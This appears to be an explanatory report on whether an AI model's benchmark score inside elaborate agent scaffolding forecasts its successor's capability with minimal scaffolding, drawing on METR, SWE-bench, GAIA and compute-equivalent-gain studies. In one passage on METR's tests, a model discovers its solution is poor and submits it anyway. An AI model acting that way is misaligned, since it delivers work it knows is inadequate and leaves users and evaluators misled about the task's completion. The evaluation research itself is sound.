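# Scaffolded performance as a forecast of the next AI model's capability

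## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a program or check whether its answer works, so developers surround it with ordinary software that does these things. The same model often scores higher on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) inside that software than it does with a plain prompt. Some people who build such systems treat the higher score as a forecast of the next model's capability. They expect work that needs elaborate software around this year's model to need very little around the next one. According to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, Boris Cherny's team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built the coding program Claude Code for the next model's capabilities rather than the current one's. That was a bet on one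 product, and it is harder to settle whether such scores work as forecasts in general. Doing so requires careful definitions of the model, the software and the forecast.

### One bug, three set-ups

In an invented example task, a model must fix a small web shop that sometimes applies a discount code twice. The model receives the bug report and the shop's code, and its repair counts if it passes a set of hidden tests.

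The model gets a single prompt containing the bug report and the file it mentions, and writes a plausible patch for that file. The hidden tests fail because the bug is in a different file, which the model never saw.

Next, a short program puts the model in a loop. The model writes a command, and the program runs it in a shell (a text interface for operating a computer) and sends back the output. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished. This time the model searches the code, finds the right file, reproduces the double discount and fixes it. But the fix breaks refunds, so some of the hidden tests still fail.

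Then a larger program runs the same loop eight times, each time on a fresh copy of the shop. It runs the shop's own tests, which happen to cover refunds, on all eight results and submits the patch that passes the most. Only the sixth patch breaks nothing, so the program picks it, and it passes the hidden tests.

The model, meaning the trained network with its weights, stayed the same throughout. Only the scaffold changed. A scaffold is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory, attempts, checks and context (the text given to the model at each step). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for an agent's tools and the code that combines them with the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed scaffold effects on a public leaderboard, also count prompts, self-critique steps, calls to other models, and sampling several answers to keep the best. Many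 engineers call the scaffold a "harness".

The invented set-ups have real counterparts. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a "basic" agent with a short prompt and two tools, Bash and Python. It also ran GPT-4 in a much more elaborate agent, which generated eight candidate actions at every step and took the one scored highest by a second model trained on human ratings.

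METR's basic agent is a minimal scaffold, meaning a simple loop with a few general tools and a short prompt, not tuned to the benchmark. A minimal scaffold can still be strong. Two open-source agents of the time, AutoGPT and an implementation of the ReAct design, did noticeably worse than the basic agent with the same model. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, with only a shell and a text editor. That was the best result at the time, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). A model's scaffolded score is therefore its score in the strongest scaffold tried on it, whatever that scaffold's size. Its minimal-scaffold score is its score in a minimal scaffold, or with a single prompt if the task needs no tools.

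Getting from the lower score to the higher one is a form of elicitation, which means working to make a given model show its full capability. Other forms include better prompts, more computation while the model answers, and fine-tuning (a further round of training). The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model could reach with better elicitation. In the shop example, an evaluator who stopped at the single prompt would have recorded a failure for a model that could do the job. Nobody can measure the gap in full, because someone may later find a better scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that performance depends so much on the prompt and the test examples that evaluators struggle to show that a system *cannot* do something.

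Some of the gap has mundane causes. METR's (2024) guidelines on elicitation separate spurious failures from real ones. Spurious failures include those caused by a bug that cuts off the task instructions, or by a model submitting without checking its answer when it has plenty of budget left. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a real failure. These categories were informed guesses from experience that METR had not tested, but the distinction matters for forecasting. If a scaffold only restores a truncated prompt, it corrects a bad measurement of the current model, and forecasters learn very little about the next one. They learn more when a scaffold gets a model past a real limitation.

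### The claim and its three readings

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write B(M, H) for the benchmark score of a model M inside a scaffold H. Their point is that an agent's score always belongs to the pair, although leaderboards usually credit the model alone. With their notation the claim fits on one line. Let N be the current model, N+1 its successor, H* the strongest scaffold tried on N, and H₀ a minimal scaffold:

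B(N, H*) carries information about B(N+1, H₀).

The claim does not concern B(N+1, H*), so the successor may gain from a scaffold too. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that more powerful models will stop needing advanced scaffolds. An Anthropic engineer who has rebuilt one scaffold across several Claude releases writes that the range of useful designs moves as models improve but does not shrink. The claim could hold even if both views are right.

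"Carries information" is loose and can be read in three ways. On the level reading, N+1 in a minimal scaffold will score about what N scored in its strongest one. The timing reading concerns the lead time, which is how long it takes a later model (N+1 or one after it) to match N's scaffolded score with a minimal scaffold. Some researchers study this using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the scaffold's improvement. On the task reading, the tasks that N solves only inside its scaffold should be the ones that N+1 newly solves without it.

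An example with invented numbers shows how some of these can hold while others fail. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Model N solves 40 in a minimal scaffold, and its strongest scaffold lets it solve those 40 plus 15 more, for a total of 55. A forecaster predicts that N+1 will score about 55, that some model will reach 55 in about twelve months, and that most of the tasks N+1 newly solves will come from those 15. Assume that later models keep solving the original 40.

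| Outcome | Minimal-scaffold score of N+1 | Newly solved tasks from the scaffold's 15 | Wait for a model that scores 55 | Readings that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 4 of 15 | 12 months | level, timing |
| B | 47 | 6 of 7 | 12 months (model N+2) | timing, task |
| C | 55 | 13 of 15 | 24 months | level, task |

In outcome A, the forecast gets the score exactly right but does no better than chance at identifying which tasks N+1 newly solves. N left 60 tasks unsolved in the minimal scaffold, and its strongest scaffold solved 15 of those. A random draw of 15 tasks from the 60 would include 3.75 of the scaffold's tasks on average, and N+1 solved four of them. This could easily happen if the scaffold solves tasks by retrying and the new model solves them by knowing more. In outcome B, the forecast looks like a failure if judged by the leaderboard score, but the scaffold had already solved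 nearly all the tasks that N+1 gained.

The Anthropic engineer's account contains a small real example of the task reading. The engineer paired Claude Opus 4.5 with a separate evaluator agent, which clicked through each application the model had built and reported bugs. The evaluator caught meaningful problems throughout. The next release, Opus 4.6, could often handle the tasks that had needed this check on its own. This evidence is one person's judgement of a few builds, without a benchmark. Part of the scaffold was also still useful, because the model built applications with fewer features when it had no planning agent.

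### Beating the trend

Models improve from one to the next anyway, so a scaffolded score can seem to predict the next model's score when it only matches the existing trend. Suppose three successive models score 30, 40 and 50 in a minimal scaffold, and 40, 50 and 60 in their strongest scaffolds. If a fourth model scores 60 in the minimal scaffold, each scaffolded score will have matched the next model's minimal-scaffold score. But extending the trend from 30, 40 and 50 would also have predicted 60 for the fourth model, without results from the stronger scaffolds.

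Suppose instead that the steps are uneven, with minimal-scaffold scores of 30, 35 and 55 and scaffolded scores of 35, 55 and 60. The minimal-scaffold score has risen by an average of 12.5 points, so extending the trend gives 67.5 for the fourth model, while the latest scaffolded score gives 60. If the fourth model scores 60 with the minimal scaffold, the scaffolded score provided information that the trend did not.

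That is what "leading indicator" requires here. Let T be the best forecast from the existing trend alone (earlier minimal-scaffold scores, release dates, training compute), and let F be a forecast that uses the same data plus the scaffolded score. Then, on average over many releases,

|B(N+1, H₀) − F| must be smaller than |B(N+1, H₀) − T|.

A single correct forecast could be luck, so it cannot establish this. The other readings of the claim also need a baseline. The baseline for timing is the date on which the trend line reaches the scaffolded score. The baseline for which tasks the next model will solve is task difficulty. A scaffold tends to solve the easier tasks among those that remain, and so will the next model, so a better-than-chance overlap between the tasks they solve is not enough to support the claim. The scaffold's list of solved tasks has to predict the next model's successes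 better than a simple difficulty ranking does, such as one based on how long each task takes a person.

The trend in scores across successive models is a strong alternative basis for a forecast. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that scores with the same deliberately simple coding scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Forecasters can also work from training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score that models can attain for a given amount of initial training compute, and checks whether a fit to earlier generations stays reliable over time.

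On other benchmarks, the scaffold adds almost nothing. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. All three scaffolds were general-purpose and differed mainly in their tools and time limits, so a more elaborate one might have helped more. But where the gap is close to zero, the level reading implies that the next model will be no better than this one, and almost any trend line would be more accurate.

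### Where the model ends and the scaffold begins

What counts as "little scaffolding" changes over time. Developers once had to prompt a model to reason step by step, and to write outside software if they wanted it to compare several answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reasoning systems that generate and compare multiple answers in their chain of thought before replying. This is roughly the eight-attempt method from the web shop example, but inside the model and without the tests.

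The same thing has happened with context management. When a long task exceeds the space available for text, compaction has the model summarise the earlier material and continue. Anthropic tried the same compaction set-up with successive models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the gains to the models becoming better at choosing what to remember. By contrast, another component stopped being useful with a newer model. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets that cleared the context. Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, and the resets became "dead weight".

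Even at a fixed date, the model and the scaffold are hard to separate. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, divides an agent into six parts and finds that reasoning and context construction are the hardest pair to separate, because a stronger model can handle messier context. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested the same model with different scaffolds on CORE-Bench. It concluded that the scaffold limits which routes to a solution are available, while the model determines how well it uses them. Alex Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, expects near-future language models to be what people now call scaffolds.

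If he is right, relabelling could make the level reading come true. A provider could put the eight attempts and the selector behind model N's public interface and sell the result as N+1, without changing the weights. A single request to N+1 would then get N's old scaffolded score.

No definition removes this problem, but a fixed convention keeps it visible. In this report, a minimal scaffold is the simplest general loop available at the time of the test. Anything the provider builds into the model or its interface by default, including long reasoning and context management, counts as part of the model. Anything someone adds from outside to raise the score, such as task-specific prompts, extra attempts or a selector, counts as scaffold. For coding in 2026, mini-SWE-agent with its single shell tool fits this definition well. The convention tracks what a user gets with little effort, which is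 usually what people want to forecast. However, a series of minimal-scaffold scores over several years reflects both better weights and scaffolding that providers have absorbed, and outsiders often cannot tell how much each contributes.

Scaffolded performance appeals to forecasters because they can run a scaffold today but can't yet run next year's model. Safety evaluators have a more pressing reason to care. A dangerous capability that now requires an elaborate scaffold may be available to anyone with a simple loop after the next release, so evaluators have to decide how large a safety margin (an allowance for improvements expected before the next evaluation) to add to their measurements. METR recommends that they later compare their projections with the performance agents achieved. The claim also matters to arguments about the limits of current AI. When a model fails with a plain prompt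 but succeeds in a scaffold, a sceptic can credit the engineers who wrote the scaffold, while an optimist can reply that the model already had the ability. If later models regularly do the same tasks in a bare loop, and sooner than the trend implied, the sceptic had only found a limit of that particular model. Otherwise, the engineers deserve more credit than the optimist gives them.

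## How much a scaffold adds to a given model

A scaffolded score can forecast something only if it differs from the minimal-scaffold score. Researchers measure the difference by changing the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks fixed. Their results range from no detectable difference to 28 percentage points, and much of that range exists because they compared different things.

### GPT-4's scaffold against GPT-4's own updates

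In March 2024, METR used one set of tasks to measure both how much scaffolding improved a model's performance and how much newer versions of the model improved it in a plain loop. The models are now obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the experiment's design still bears on the claim more directly than most later work does.

The set had 195 tasks in 12 families, including building small web servers, repairing faulty servers and making rough numerical estimates. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, and scores had levelled off by that point.

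METR first tested the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions. It solved 5% of the tasks in the basic scaffold. OpenAI's June 2023 version, built on the same raw model, solved 30% in the same scaffold. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in stages, switching to OpenAI's own format for calling tools, adding tools for browsing and file editing, and finally using the elaborate agent that chooses among eight candidate actions. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Both the 30% and the 38% had a margin of error of about six points either way.

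OpenAI's further training therefore added about three times as many points as METR's scaffold work. But METR never tested the raw model in its strongest scaffold, so nobody knows whether its score there would have predicted the 30%. The step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 is a better test. In the strongest scaffold, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by roughly 25 points, about as much as OpenAI's further training had added to GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have scored somewhere near 13%. GPT-4 scored 30% in the basic scaffold, so a forecaster using the level reading would have predicted less than half of its actual score. More work on that older model might have reduced the error, because METR had developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and simply reused them on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

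The numbers could be off in either direction. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% is probably too low. It also included some task families only after seeing a related agent succeed at them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

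### Commercial coding scaffolds against simple loops

By 2026 AI companies had put far more work into scaffolds than METR could in 2024. In February 2026 METR checked whether two of the best-known scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would raise its estimates of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

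METR's usual scaffolds are ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and raters choose the best one to run. Codex is closer to ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a simple loop at its core, but the main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both commercial products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds and tell the model to keep a to-do list, and their developers tune them to their own models.

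METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. It checked whether the differences could be due to chance with a bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times and recalculates the time horizons for each sample. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

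Only the Opus test compares an elaborate scaffold with a minimal one, because Triframe is also elaborate. In METR's preliminary runs, GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. GPT-5 may therefore have gained something from Triframe that it did not get from Codex.

METR checked whether the commercial scaffolds had run out of tokens. It had allowed 8 million tokens per task for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. When it plotted each agent's score against token use, counting unfinished runs as failures, the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. Other doubts remain because METR described its connections to the two products as unpolished and tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that might suit Codex better.

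In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran a larger comparison with newer models. They tested seven, including Claude Opus 5.5, with Claude Code, the minimal mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding product. Most attempts were at software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The agents worked offline because, in early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had fetched the published fix.

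Liu and Han also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that earlier comparisons had mostly left out. On the 45 hardest repairs, two identical runs typically disagreed on 13% of the tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13% of the outcomes, and changing the model changed 26%. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier repairs, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

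There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the easier repairs, apparently because it does not let the model continue an answer that hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the hard repairs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the easier ones.

A model can score higher or lower in its own company's scaffold than in a general one. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared each model in its company's scaffold and in Inspect, a general evaluation framework, on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its company's scaffold, and the GLM model scored 6.8 points lower. For Claude, GPT and Qwen, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

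### A larger gap on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on the 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions in GAIA's public set, with three attempts at each. Before collecting the data, Starace registered predictions, including one that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

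The baseline was ReAct. In the second scaffold, Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then receives a fresh prompt to carry it out.

An error in Anthropic's web-fetching interface cut short many of the Claude runs, almost all in the two structured scaffolds. The table gives Level 2 scores in per cent, with those runs counted as wrong. The scores in brackets exclude them.

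| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus 4.7 scored 55.8% in ReAct and 83.7% in Planner-Actor-Rater, a gap of 28 points. Counting the interrupted runs as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The 14-point figure treats interface faults as failures of the scaffold, but the 28-point figure could be too high if the interface tended to fail on hard questions. Starace completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, and every missing run came from a Claude model.

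Scaffold effects varied from model to model, but they did not shrink with capability as Starace had predicted. With the interrupted runs excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold at Level 1 fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

The Level 2 result depends heavily on ReAct, which had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and had no text editor. Some of the 28 points may come from these differences in tools. Planner-Actor-Rater and the planner-then-executor scaffold had identical tools, and their scores differ by about 1 point with Opus, about 4 with Sonnet and GPT-5.5, 11 with Gemini and 26 with Haiku. On this fairer comparison, Haiku, the weakest model, is by far the most sensitive to the scaffold, much as Starace had predicted. But neither scaffold is minimal, so these results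 don't show how much Opus would gain over a simple loop with the same tools.

Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs. An outside planner may partly make up for the missing reasoning. Since built-in reasoning counts as part of the model here, the ReAct scores probably understate what the models can do in a minimal scaffold today.

The gap between the best and worst scaffold can also overstate how much a scaffold adds, because the worst one may lower the model's score. Haiku's 26-point gap at Level 2 is partly due to the planner-then-executor scaffold, in which it scored lower than in ReAct. Its improvement over ReAct was 19 points, or 11 with the interrupted runs counted as wrong.

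### What five scaffolds solve between them

Two scaffolds with similar totals can solve different tasks. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source agents on the 300 software repairs in SWE-bench Lite, all using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The best agent solved 147 repairs. At least one of the five solved 184, but all five solved only 52. The comparison is in an appendix to the paper, which is about automatic scaffold design and used the newer GPT-5 mini for its main experiments.

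Hao and colleagues conclude that each scaffold steers the model towards different problems by changing what it inspects and which checks it runs. They treat the 37 repairs that the best agent missed as recoverable with a better scaffold. Some probably are, but chance would also make the scaffolds' combined total larger than any single scaffold's. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of fixing a certain bug, whichever scaffold it uses. One run succeeds 30% of the time, while at least one of five runs succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Researchers call the second figure pass@5, or pass@k for k attempts. The appendix describes no repeated runs, so we can't separate the scaffolds' strengths from the benefit of five tries.

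Liu and Han's repeated runs suggest that chance accounts for much of the disagreement between scaffolds over which tasks they solve. They compared pairs of scaffolds on tasks where only one of the pair succeeded in each of two rounds. If each scaffold had its own specialities, the same one should have solved the task both times. That happened on 5 tasks, while on 7 the successful scaffold changed. The sample is tiny and covers only two Qwen models, and the agents of 2024 may have differed more from one another than these three products do. Repetition also doesn't remove all the disagreement. In *From Evidence to Action*, a case counted as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded, yet the two scaffolds for Qwen still disagreed on 134 of 570 cases. One alone solved 75 and the other alone solved 59.

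Also, none of these agents could have scored 184 on its own. A scaffold would reach that total only by running all five and picking the working repair each time without seeing the hidden tests, and a real selector would make mistakes.

This matters most when the claim is about which tasks the next model will solve. If a forecaster runs a minimal and an elaborate scaffold once each and lists the tasks that only the elaborate one solved, many of those successes will be luck, and there is no reason to expect the next model to solve those tasks. Running each scaffold several times would give a better list, of tasks on which the elaborate scaffold actually raised the success rate.

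### Why the measurements disagree

The kind of task partly explains why the gap is almost nothing in some cases and 14 to 28 points in others. For software repair, a shell already lets the model search, edit and test the code, so a more elaborate scaffold can add little. Other tasks leave more for the scaffold to organise. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Rodionov changed a single instruction so that the agent stopped and reported when it had difficulties, after which a script reminded it of its goal and let it carry on. This change raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3 but had small and mixed effects on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

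Rodionov also ran a scaffold built for ARC-AGI-3, and it scored higher still. It organised the agent's work by level and attempt but gave the agent no extra game rules or solutions. Adding one of its functions, a script that restarts a lost game, to the general scaffold closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the two scaffolds' scores. The agent already had instructions for restarting, so the improvement came from no longer relying on it to follow them.

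Hao and colleagues' main experiment shows similar variation within programming. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read the records of GPT-5 mini's attempts and rewrite its scaffold. On problems with NumPy, a numerical library, GPT-5 mini scored 62% with a scaffold that used step-by-step reasoning and 77% with the rewritten one. On repairs to the web framework Django, the score rose only from 58.3% to 60.2%. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the scaffold Codex even hurt the model Kimi on one benchmark and helped it on another, with Kimi scoring below its baseline on a set of software repairs and above it on the other benchmark.

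The measured gain from a scaffold depends as much on the baseline as on the task. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Anyone who used 19.1% as the baseline would credit better scaffolding with 54 points that came from fixing the connection. METR's 2024 baseline worked properly, which is one reason METR's later improvements look modest.

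A scaffold can also seem better designed when it only uses more computation. Rodionov's gains came with higher costs, and the experiment did not test the old instruction with the same spending. The final version of METR's 2024 scaffold used about twice as many tokens for a given number of steps. But computation can't explain everything. METR's fourfold increase in tokens made almost no difference to Opus 4.5's performance, and in Starace's experiment ReAct made the most tool calls, averaging 22 per Level 2 attempt against about 9 and 6 for the other scaffolds.

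People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while benchmarks run them without a user. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A person checking in would probably have told it to try something else. Autonomous tests can therefore miss some of what these products add in normal use, although they are the right tests for predicting what a model will do without supervision.

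### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

Many developers expect complex scaffolding to add less as base models get better, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) says this will probably happen. Published SWE-bench scores fit this expectation. In the figures collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, GPT-4o ranges from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%. Opus 4.5 scores 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much richer scaffold.

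A model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to gain, so a fairer measure is the share of remaining failures that a better scaffold removes. Moving from the weakest to the strongest scaffold removed 20% of GPT-4o's failures, while moving to OpenHands removed about 3% of Opus 4.5's. The gap between scaffolds therefore narrowed by more than the lack of room would explain. However, these scores come from different developers rather than one controlled experiment. The weakest scaffold for GPT-4o was also an early design, so part of the narrowing may reflect better simple scaffolds rather than better models.

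*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) suggests that scaffolds may add less to stronger models. In its experiments, stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and the average score rose by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 72 runs. These scaffolds worked by correcting the small model's mistakes. A stronger model leaves fewer mistakes to correct, and a scaffold that intervenes too often can spoil answers that were already right.

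The gap can reappear on harder tasks. Opus 4.7 had almost no gap at Level 1 of GAIA and a large one at Level 2, although the unequal tools weaken that evidence. Starace suggests that strong models may have had too little room to improve at Level 1. Rodionov's result is stronger evidence, since the specialised ARC-AGI-3 scaffold kept its lead even with GPT-5.6 Sol. The measurements are consistent with the gap closing on tasks a simple loop can already handle but persisting on tasks that require long exploration or careful control, a difference that an average over all tasks would hide.

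The scaffold's effect can grow or shrink even between a model and its direct replacement. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which measured compliance rather than capability, tested how well models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. The choice of scaffold had a significant effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash but no detectable effect on its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On Liu and Han's 45 hard software repairs, the older model solved between 19 and 23 tasks depending on the scaffold and the run, and the newer one between 20 and 27. OpenCode was the worst scaffold for the older model and the best for the newer one.

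## Converting a scaffold's gain into training compute and time

A 14-point gain on GAIA may represent a very different amount of progress from a 14-point gain on a set of software repairs. To compare such gains, forecasters estimate how much extra training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, would produce the same improvement. Because developers have increased training compute at a fairly steady rate, forecasters can then convert that estimate into time. If a scaffold raises a score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the time developers need to increase compute fivefold is a rough forecast of how long it will take a later model to reach that score without the scaffold.

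### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a common unit for scaffolds, prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
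3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

The definition also requires compute-optimal training, meaning no smaller budget would have given the same performance. Suppose a model scores 40 on its own and 50 in a scaffold, and a model of the same family with five times the training compute scores 50 on its own. The scaffold's CEG is then 5.

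Step 3 is hard because researchers rarely have a model that scores exactly p* and can't afford to train one. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model had used ten times the compute and still lost, matching the smaller one would have taken more than ten times the compute, so most of their values are lower bounds. Most of the fourteen techniques they examined had a CEG above 5.

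Only one of those values belongs to an agent scaffold. In LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), the model writes code, tests it and reflects on what went wrong, while the software keeps a tree of attempts and explores the promising branches further. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a plain prompt containing a few solved examples. Neither model's training compute is public, but common estimates are 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so the CEG is above 10. LATS used about 80 times as much compute to answer each problem, since it can search eight levels deep, with five attempts per level and two model calls per attempt.

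The result may not hold for longer tasks. In METR's 2024 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo with the strongest scaffold scored well below GPT-4 with the basic one, so the strongest scaffold's CEG would be below 10 if the same compute estimates apply.

A second case comes from school maths problems. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) had a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each problem. A verifier, which was the same model fine-tuned to judge solutions, then picked the one it rated highest. This beat a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned to answer directly. OpenAI trained all sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so compute is proportional to size, and Davidson and colleagues put the CEG above 26. (175 divided by 6 is actually 29. Their 26 matches the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they use in another example.)

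These comparisons were possible because the larger model already existed in both cases. A forecaster who puts a new scaffold on today's best model has no larger model to compare it with, and so must extrapolate the curve of score against compute beyond the last known point. Davidson and colleagues tried this with Minerva, a version of the language model PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, and their attempt shows that such extrapolation can go badly wrong.

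On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so its fine-tuning was worth at least a 67-fold increase in training compute. A more exact figure comes from fitting a straight line to PaLM's scores against the logarithm of training compute and extending it to Minerva's score. This gives a 1,700-fold increase for the fine-tuning alone, and a 1,200,000-fold increase when Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one.

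The size of that number comes from the way a straight line on a logarithmic scale turns points into multiples. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s points, an enhancement that adds Δ points has

CEG = 10^(Δ/s).

PaLM's score on MATH rose slowly with compute, so s was small, and Minerva's gain was about six times s. If each tenfold increase in compute had added twice as many points, the same gain would have given a CEG of roughly 1,100. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high and doubted that a straight line described how the scores grow. They were similarly cautious about their second estimate for LATS, which was about 400 on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and came from a line through only two points.

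### What the estimates can support

A technique's CEG can vary widely between benchmarks. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to call tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a CEG above 20 on some factual and mathematical benchmarks but about 1 on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

Step-by-step prompting is a more worrying example, because its CEG changed with the models. With PaLM, Davidson and colleagues got a CEG of about 9 on two sets of maths word problems. With newer models on eight other benchmarks, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of them. The eighth gave 0.05, a meaningless value, because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one. The new benchmarks were mostly less mathematical, which explains part of the drop. But the largest PaLM had also been trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful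 than it is and so inflated any CEG measured against it.

A value such as "above 26" is a lower bound on the gain for one favourable benchmark, and the typical gain may be smaller. Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well, and when a benchmark had several valid pairs of models, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the pair with the highest CEG.

The CEG has no meaning for agent scaffolds on tasks that need tools, because no amount of training compute would let a bare model match the scaffolded version. Davidson and colleagues therefore left most agents out of their estimates and suggested comparing an elaborate agent with a simpler one instead, though they had little data for such comparisons in 2023. In this report, the minimal scaffold is the simpler agent.

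The gain also depends on the size and quality of the model. A scaffold with a CEG of 10 on GPT-3.5 may not help a model that already plans and checks its own work. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested this on machine-learning engineering and found that search trees, planners and teams of workers gave strong agents a poor and often negative return compared with a plain coding session. If a scaffold lowers the score, its CEG is below 1. Controlled experiments could show how such gains change with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes experiments on a scaled-down GPT-2. These tested changes to the model's design and training rather than scaffolds, but they illustrate the method, which is to train models with and without a change and measure how much extra compute makes up the difference.

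Multiplying the CEGs of two enhancements can also overstate their combined gain. A planning scaffold and sampling many answers might each have a CEG of 10, but if both correct the same careless errors, their combined CEG might be 12 or 15 rather than 100. Davidson and colleagues suspected such diminishing returns but found few papers that measured enhancements both separately and together.

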